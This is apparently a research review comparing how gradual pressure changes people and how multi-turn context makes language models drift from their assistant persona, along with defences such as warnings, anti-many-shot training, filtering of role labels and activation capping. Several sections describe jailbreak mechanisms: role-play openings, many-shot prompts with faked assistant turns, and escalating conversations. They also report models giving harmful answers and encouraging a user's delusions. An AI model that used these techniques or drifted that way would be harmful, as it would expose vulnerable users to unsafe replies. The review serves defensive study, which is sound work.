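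Lu and colleagues tracked drift in three models by having three other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the tested models received no system prompt. They drifted slightly in coding and writing but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

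The later averages include only the conversations that were still going, sometimes as few as ten, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. All three models are also much less capable than the best current models, and none reasoned before answering.

### Whether drift has momentum

Lu and colleagues also tested how much of the drift they could predict from the user's latest message, which they converted into numbers that represent its meaning. These numbers accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position in its reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations tended to be near the assistant end. Replies to emotional disclosures, requests for a particular author's voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to be far from it.

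The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. The latest message predicts the model's new position better than it predicts the change in position. If each message moved the model a certain distance from its previous position, the message would predict the change better, because the new position would also depend on all the earlier messages. Drift is therefore probably not a simple sum of small pushes.

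These results don't rule out some momentum in the drift. The movement between two replies depends on two messages, and the prediction used only the second. If a user writes about grief five times in a row, each message predicts a position far from the assistant end, but none predicts much movement from the previous reply. The 10% figure would therefore be low even if the model's earlier position had some influence on its next one.

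User messages also reflect the earlier conversation, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who writes on the twelfth turn that the model is the only one who understands them is responding to eleven earlier replies. A warm reply may prompt a more personal message, which prompts a warmer reply. The conversation would then tend to keep moving in that direction even if the model responded only to the latest message, because the user would still be responding to what came before.

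To test whether earlier turns contribute to the drift, a researcher has to keep the last message the same and change what came before. Lu and colleagues did this with short conversations. They wrote 2,750 openings that each assigned the model a role and asked an unrelated question, then followed each opening with the same 440 harmful questions. The further the model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful answers next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation between openings. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

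Earlier text affects a model's answer even when the final message is fixed. But the correlation between distance from the assistant persona and harmful answers is weak evidence about slow drift, because the role instructions moved the models away from that persona at once and were still in the context when the harmful question arrived. The kind of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

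In one longer conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who deals in illegal financial tips. The model moved away from the assistant end of the axis and consistently answered unethical questions. When the user switched to ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the normal range within a few turns. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the attempts, so the role evidently still had some influence even after the model's position looked normal.

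### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, kept the last message the same in much longer conversations. They collected 57 real work sessions with coding agents, contributed by 29 people, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied the context at various points, added a question such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then deleted the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length and layout. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant.

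Of 23 models given the same session of 1,242 user turns, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a typical case, the model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower and GPT-6 was almost unaffected.

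The history therefore mattered, but the effect did not build up. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. These tests mostly used a fixed amount of history, which could hide a build-up, but the full history gave the same pattern. A shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, had about as much effect as the real one. Compaction, in which a coding agent replaces a long history with a summary to save space, changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average across 169 events.

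The change looks more like a switch to the manner of someone in the middle of a job than a gradual drift. A few pages of informal work may be enough for a model to infer what kind of exchange it is in. Most of the 23 models were also reading a transcript that Claude had produced, so some may have picked up Claude's manner.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 points in the main judge's scores, but when Ding and colleagues compared five judges, the scores differed even on the direction of the gap. Naming a favourite language is also very different from giving a harmful answer.

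The finding seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that models stayed close to the assistant persona in coding conversations. But Lu and colleagues measured the models as they answered coding questions, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. That kind of message was associated with drift in the earlier study. The two measures may also capture different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed a model's internal state along one such axis, they could not reproduce the change in its scores.

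### Changes in stated views and in actions

Drift can also affect a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng and colleagues asked models for their view on a question before and after a task. In one version, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In another, a model read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model choose between actions that each implied a view, such as picking a vegan restaurant.

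| Model | Stated views changed after debate | Actions changed after debate | Stated views changed after reading | Actions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

In a debate, an opponent tries to change the model's mind, so only the reading results show what happens without a persuader. The figures for reading are smaller, but they aren't directly comparable with those for debate because the questions were different. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice. Jordan's repeated requests, with no conversation in between, drew mixed replies in up to 15% of cases. However, random changes should go in both directions, and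 stated views after reading consistently moved towards the politics of the text.

The texts did not seem to change the model's answers mainly by supplying arguments on the questions. On a selected set of conservative texts and survey questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, and the rate was still 90% when the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Perhaps a long text with a strong outlook suggests what sort of person is speaking, and the model then answers other questions as such a person would. But 200 sentences are a small part of a long book, so plenty of relevant argument may have remained.

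The researchers also varied the length of one-sided persuasion from two to ten rounds, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, and actions changed more as the conversation went on. The odds account of many-shot prompting offers a simpler explanation for this than comparing the model to a person who first pays lip service to a view and later lives by it. If the model's choice of action starts further from even odds than its stated view does, the same growing evidence will change it later.

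A model's behaviour can also change before its stated answers do. Leins and colleagues cite work by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues in which models assigned a persona still gave answers that fitted it when asked directly, while their unprompted behaviour in conversation drifted away from it.

### Models talking to each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with no person present to steer them. They converted each reply into numbers representing its content and style, and compared where the conversations ended up.

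When two copies of the same model debated each other, they started in much the same place as other pairs but gradually moved to an end state typical of that model, whatever the topic. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, increasingly commented on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors, a term from physics and mathematics for a state that a system settles into from many starting points. The models reached similar end states even when the researchers gave them no side to argue, so the debate format wasn't the cause.

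When two different models talked to each other, their last replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the end states each reached when talking to a copy of itself. Some models shifted toward their partners more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it would have with its own copy) to 1 (it ended where its partner would have with the partner's own copy), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67.

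People who already lean the same way often become more extreme when they talk among themselves. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who liked Charles de Gaulle came to like him more after discussing him. But when copies of the same language model talked without assigned sides, they settled at a steady position instead of becoming more extreme. With assigned sides, some models softened their positions, Grok 4.1 hardly changed its own, and a GPT model told to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up supporting it.

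There is at least one case of mutual escalation, however. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 report that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in more than 90% of conversations. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. The exchange would then have real momentum, but neither copy would need a state of its own that builds up, since each reads only the transcript.

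### Attention to instructions

An older explanation of drift is that a model's attention to its opening instructions fades as the conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on models that are now old in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French or always sound joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They checked after each round whether a copy still followed its instructions, and found that on average it did so less and less.

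If a model spread its attention evenly over the context, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it at 1,000 tokens and 2.5% at 4,000. In a smaller version of the model, the share that one attention head gave to the prompt instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues point out that this shows only that drift and falling attention happen together. But when they artificially raised the attention to the prompt, the model followed its instructions better, which suggests that attention plays some part.

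Inattention to the system prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the copies also began to follow their partner's instructions, which they had never seen. A model that paid too little attention to its prompt might stop writing in French, but this wouldn't make it joyful. It must have picked up the joyful tone from its partner's messages. The models in Lu and colleagues' conversations also drifted, even though they had no system prompt.

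Some apparent drift has a more mundane cause. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else after a series of automated check-ins. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetition had worn the persona away. But in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, the agent never made this mistake.

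The software caused this by sending the persona instructions when a session began but not when it resumed. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, including all ten with a single check-in, and more check-ins did not make failure more likely. The agent stayed in character in all 20 tests where it had talked with a person as Paul just before the instructions disappeared, because it still had that earlier text to go by.

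Paul also differed from the models in the therapy-like conversations, which drifted away from the default assistant, because it lost an assigned character and fell back on that default. Both changes are called "drift", but they are unlikely to have a single cause.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so companies' reports on their own products are useful even when they give few details. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in August, after cases of people using ChatGPT while in acute crisis. It says that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

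A company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product, so the admission is good evidence that the problem occurs. It is weak evidence about the cause. Since the weights stay the same, the loss must come from the context's effect on the replies. The statement gives no failure rates, and a conversation of several hundred messages offers more chances of a bad reply than a short one. People in severe distress may also have longer and more difficult conversations than other users.

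The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated model was over 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations. Determining whether length still affects reliability would require a comparison with equally difficult short conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that after further changes, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from the company's own tests of long conversations, which used deliberately hard cases. Without the starting rates, the percentages don't show how often the model still fails.

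According to OpenAI's update, a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, so the company trained the model to take those signs into account. A model that misses them gives the conversation's history too little weight. In the therapy-like conversations, however, the history seemed to have too much influence, at least through the user's messages. Simply reducing the influence of earlier text might therefore make a model more likely to miss signs of distress.

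### What accumulates in a closed group

People also change slowly without anyone managing the process. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington, a small, isolated women's college in Vermont. Most came from conservative families, while their teachers were mostly liberal. During the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students. When Newcomb traced former students more than twenty years later, most had kept their liberal views, and many had friends and husbands who shared them.

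The changes at Bennington built up partly in the students' memories and habits and partly in other people. A student who became more liberal gained friends who expected her to stay that way, and after she left she could surround herself with people who would help her keep those views. The same happens to someone who joins a cult, except that the group plans much of it.

Only the text accumulates during a conversation with a model. The model doesn't form habits or become harder to change as the conversation goes on, except in so far as the text makes some continuations more likely. This may be why an ordinary technical question can bring a drifting model back so quickly, whereas an unrelated question would not have made a Bennington senior conservative again.

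Sorting complicates both cases. The counts of people who left Unification Church workshops showed that it can be mistaken for persuasion. The Bennington figures compare different classes, so early departures by students who disliked the college would have made the later years look more liberal. Users also abandon conversations they don't enjoy, so the very long conversations in a company's records come disproportionately from people who liked how the model was responding.

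Most of the lasting effects of a conversation between a person and a model are on the person. A lonely user who talks to a chatbot every evening remembers the earlier conversations, may see friends less often and may come to depend on the replies. A new chat returns the model to its default state, apart from any saved notes, such as the short safety summaries that OpenAI introduced with its 2026 update and keeps for a limited time. The earlier conversations still affect the user, so if the latest message largely determines how far a model moves from its assistant persona, their first message after three weeks of such evenings may move the model most of the way back to where the last conversation ended.

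## What weakens or reverses the effect in people and in models

Comparing remedies is another way to compare mechanisms. If gradual pressure works on people and models through the same process, whatever protects people should have a counterpart that protects models. But a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause, since paracetamol lowers a fever whether flu or malaria caused it. A remedy that works only on people or only on models is often more informative.

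### Time away and fresh conversations

Starting a new conversation is the most reliable way to stop the effect in a model, because it removes the text that was causing it. Leaving the room doesn't do the same for a person, who still remembers what happened there.

Leaving still helps people when the pressure comes from being in the room, and some limits on interrogation work this way. In England and Wales, the police can normally hold a suspect without charge for no more than 24 hours, and must allow eight continuous hours of rest in that time. Courts there have also thrown out confessions that officers obtained by lying about the evidence. American law sets no general limit on hours of questioning and usually allows such lies, although Illinois and Oregon banned them in 2021 for suspects under 18.

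Nobody has randomly assigned real suspects to shorter interrogations, so the evidence for these limits is indirect. In the sleep experiment by Frenda and colleagues, 50% of participants who had stayed awake all night signed the false confession when first asked, compared with 18% of those who had slept. The style of questioning also matters. British police now mostly use open questions and don't start by assuming guilt. Meissner and colleagues (2014) pooled laboratory experiments and found that this approach led to fewer false confessions than accusatory questioning, without reducing the number of true ones.

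Time away does not weaken every kind of pressure on people. The householders in the lawn-sign experiment had about two weeks between the small request and the large one, and the effect was still strong. When the same person made both requests, a gap of two days turned a drop in agreement into a rise. Rest removes fatigue but does not change what people have concluded about themselves, so a delay that helps a tired suspect resist pressure may also help a salesman get agreement.

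Correcting a false belief doesn't fully remove its influence on a person either. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. But the misinformation still had an influence of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations afterwards, and more of that influence remained when people had thought up reasons for the false claim themselves. Gradual pressure often gets people to think up such reasons, as when a suspect works out how he might have committed the crime.

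An experimenter can compare correcting a claim in a model's context with deleting it. A correction leaves the original claim in the context, much as it leaves a person's memory of it in place. If the claim still influenced the model after a correction, especially when the model had written arguments for it, the model would resemble people in a fairly specific way.

A new conversation is also less of a reset when something carries over from the old one. Some chat services save notes about a user and add them to later contexts. A note recording that the assistant had agreed to drop its usual caution would work much like a planted answer. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, replacing the history with a summary hardly changed the models' manner, which suggests that a summary may be enough to preserve an effect. But the effect also appeared early in those sessions, so a little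 new work might have brought it back. Training on the transcript could also affect conversations with other users, because it changes the weights. An operator can delete a saved note much more easily than undo training.

The difference in resets mainly shows where the influence is stored, in a person's memory or in a model's context.

People can also leave before they decide, sleep on the offer and ask a friend. A model can refuse, but it normally has to reply to every message, and any reasoning it does first happens with the persuasive text still in its context. Developers can give it other options, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it let two Claude models end conversations in its chat app in rare cases of persistent abuse. The user could still start a new conversation immediately.

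A developer could also pass the latest request to a second copy of the model that hasn't read the conversation, much as a person might consult a friend who hasn't heard the sales pitch. This would remove the influence of earlier agreement. But the second copy would do badly against an escalating conversation whose last message looks innocent by itself, because it wouldn't see the earlier messages that reveal the conversation's purpose, whereas a sensible friend would ask what had led up to the question.

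### Warnings

People who expect an attempt to persuade them usually resist it better. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit of 12 studies, in which people who were warned were less persuaded by the message that followed. The average correlation between being warned and resisting persuasion was 0.18. If half of the people are persuaded overall, this corresponds to about 41% of those who were warned and 59% of those who weren't.

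Warnings can have the opposite effect before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured opinions between the warning and the message, Wood and Quinn found that warnings moved people towards the position they expected to hear by 0.37 standard deviations. They suggest that people shift early so that they have less to concede later and don't look gullible. When the experimenter cancelled the message, opinions tended to shift back.

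Whether warnings move opinions towards or away from the expected position seems to depend on how much the topic matters to people. In three experiments that varied this, warnings moved opinions away from that position by 0.23 to 0.35 standard deviations when the outcome would soon affect the participants, and towards it by 0.02 to 0.35 when it wouldn't. Each result could be due to chance on its own, but all three experiments showed the same pattern.

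Reactance explains the early shift poorly. It predicts that people will resist most when they are warned that the speaker wants to change their minds. Yet such warnings moved people further towards the speaker's position (0.42 standard deviations) than warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's view (0.22).

A warning can protect a model against many-shot prompting. In one test by Anil and colleagues, putting a caution about such attacks before and after the user's text cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting examples of refusals before the text lowered it only to 54%. The warning was effective despite the hundreds of examples in the prompt, probably because post-training gives instructions much more weight than single examples. The warning may also weaken the examples as evidence of how the assistant behaves, by indicating that they could be fake.

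Warnings thus help both people and models, but perhaps for different reasons. To test this better, an experimenter could tell a model that it will soon read a strong argument for some position, then ask for its opinion before showing the argument. A model that imitates people might shift toward the position at this point, as they do, while one that treats the warning as an instruction to be careful should not.

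A warning about a tactic seems to protect a model more than noticing the tactic unaided. The reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested sometimes identified flattery while reasoning about a reply, but persuasion raised their compliance by 16 points overall. The researchers suggest that this susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning.

The rise was smaller than in their earlier study of a model that did not reason first. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but the earlier study also used an easier request, which may explain the difference. A better test would compare the same model's replies to a single request with and without a note pointing out the tactic. A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with what caused its answer, as with Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

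People can also see through a tactic and still be influenced. Chan and Sengupta (2010) showed participants a shop's leaflet that flattered its readers. When participants gave their considered opinion of the shop, they allowed for its motive, but a test of their automatic reactions still showed a more favourable attitude. This resembles the models' behaviour, though a person's automatic reaction may have nothing in common with whatever produces a model's answer.

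### Practice against weak attacks

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire looked for a way to help people resist persuasion, partly because of alarm about brainwashing in Korea. He reasoned that people may be easy to sway on beliefs they have never had to defend, just as someone raised in a germ-free home may catch the first infection they meet. To test this, he chose beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal.

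In McGuire's 1961 experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis, students who read no attack on such beliefs rated them at about 12.6 out of 15. An attack without any preparation lowered the rating to about 6.6. Reading arguments in favour of the belief beforehand helped only a little. Students who had instead read weak objections and replies to them still rated the belief at about 10.3 after the attack. McGuire called this inoculation. In later experiments, it protected people about as well against new objections as against those they had already read, and the protection started to fade after about two weeks.

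The effects are smaller when people face everyday misinformation. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell credible information from false by 0.20 standard deviations. This means about 58% of inoculated people would do better than the average person who wasn't inoculated. The estimated effect on intention to share misinformation was larger, at 0.35 standard deviations, but so uncertain that it could be zero.

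Ackerman and Panickssery similarly trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. In many of them, an assistant misbehaved repeatedly and then answered the last question properly, and the training rewarded only that last answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included so that the model would keep its useful ability to learn from examples.

Before training, the model was highly susceptible to the longest attacks that fit in its context, usually ones with 48 examples. After training, these attacks almost never worked, even when the harmful questions came from collections not used in training. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

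Training can protect a model by making the unwanted behaviour less likely at the start, by making the model learn it more slowly from examples, or both. The difference between these two effects matters in a long context. This table uses the formula from the section on many-shot prompting with invented numbers. The evidence is either 0.6 or 0.3 times the square root of the number of examples.

| Starting log-odds | Strength of evidence | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability after 256 examples |
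|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.6 | 100 | 97% |
| −9 | 0.6 | 225 | 65% |
| −6 | 0.3 | 400 | 23% |
| −9 | 0.3 | 900 | 1.5% |

Ackerman and Panickssery report that their training slowed the model's learning from examples, unlike the standard post-training of the Claude models. When the examples contained insults, for instance, adding more no longer made another insult more likely. On one set of harmful questions, the model still learned a little from each example. They estimate that attacks using those questions would begin to work at about 256 examples, more than they could test. It isn't clear whether the result would hold for a larger model.

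A simple filter also stopped the attacks on three of the four sets of questions, even without training. Chat systems use hidden labels to mark who is speaking, and an attacker can include these labels in a message to make invented replies look like the assistant's own. The filter removes them, so the attacker has to make up imitation labels. This is roughly like banning false evidence in interrogations. The result fits the finding that models give more weight to an answer labelled as their own, although the imitation labels may just look less like a real conversation.

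Inoculation and this kind of training both show an attack together with a good response, and both protect against attacks that were not part of the preparation. But they may work differently. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, inoculation requires enough threat, the recognition that one's position is vulnerable, to trigger resistance. A person who feels this threat may then think of new counter-arguments. Training only has to make a proper answer more likely after a certain kind of text, which doesn't require any sense of vulnerability.

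Testing whether the protection extends to other kinds of pressure would show more about what the model has learned. It may have learned only to ignore long lists of bad answers. An escalating conversation that contains few or no bad answers should then work as well as before. If the model has instead learned to keep to its standards whatever the assistant did earlier, it should resist both the lists and the escalation.

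### Reminders of the intended role

Leins and colleagues tested several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. After every four turns, the models also acted as judges and rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms.

A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced drift by 22–27%, and repeating the full description of the student reduced it by 35–38%. Giving reminders only after the ratings showed drift worked no better than giving them on a fixed schedule. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used a separate model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write specific instructions, such as to show a certain symptom more often.

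The 87% is partly due to the instructions targeting the same 18 symptoms that the judges then scored. It shows that a model can return to a role when someone tells it exactly what has changed. If the only problem had been that the original instruction lost influence, repeating the full description should have worked about as well.

These were assigned characters, and an assistant that has stopped refusing is a different problem. Leins and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which reminding a model of its identity made it significantly less susceptible to manipulation. Ding and colleagues also tested the default assistant, in the long coding sessions. They inserted a short exchange that reminded the model what it was and demonstrated the intended style of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off during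 the tests. But their control exchanges suggest that much of the effect came from the interruption itself, regardless of its content. They also measured only the model's manner, not its refusals.

Reminding people of their values has had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2008, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before a test cheated less when they could get away with it. A much larger replication ten years later did not find this effect. People seldom forget that cheating is wrong, so a reminder adds little. A model also retains its training, but its behaviour depends so much on context that a few sentences can change it. On present evidence, reminders work better on models than on people, which makes it doubtful that they work the same way in both.

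### Holding a model near its usual persona

Instead of adding text to the conversation, Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal state. Their method, activation capping, keeps the model from moving too far away from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model, v is the axis (scaled to a length of 1), and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. τ is the lowest position allowed, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old h. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 8, then 8 − 5 = 3, and the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, so h stays the same. If the position is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, which is less than 0, so subtracting −2 times v moves the position up to 5.

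The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position. They applied the cap to every token in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to attacks that tell the model to play a bad character fell by nearly 60%. The models did as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Many harmful answers remained. Cutting the original success rates of such attacks by 60% would leave them at 26% to 35%, far above the rate for the same questions without an attack. The researchers also picked the best of many settings, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new attacks.

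They then replayed some of the conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages but with the cap applied. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In the replay, it answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusions. In another, it still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people. The replays can't show how users would have responded to these better answers, and their responses might have improved a real conversation further.

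Capping doesn't change the transcript, so the improvement must come from the change in the model's internal state. This is good evidence that these attacks work partly by moving the model away from its assistant persona. Some of the remaining failures may involve harmful characters that lie close to the assistant on this axis. Capping might also do little against an escalating conversation in which the model keeps its assistant persona but doesn't recognise the harm.

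Psychologists cannot hold a person's sense of self fixed while a recruiter talks to them. The nearest comparison is between people with more and less settled self-images, and there a settled self-image strengthened the effect. In Burger and Guadagno's experiment, a small request made people more likely to agree to a larger one only if they had a clear idea of who they were. But those requests, which involved letters and food drives, were for good causes, and people who are sure they are helpful have good reason to help again. The experiment could not show whether a firm self-image might protect the same people against a request to do harm, as the assistant persona seems to protect a model.
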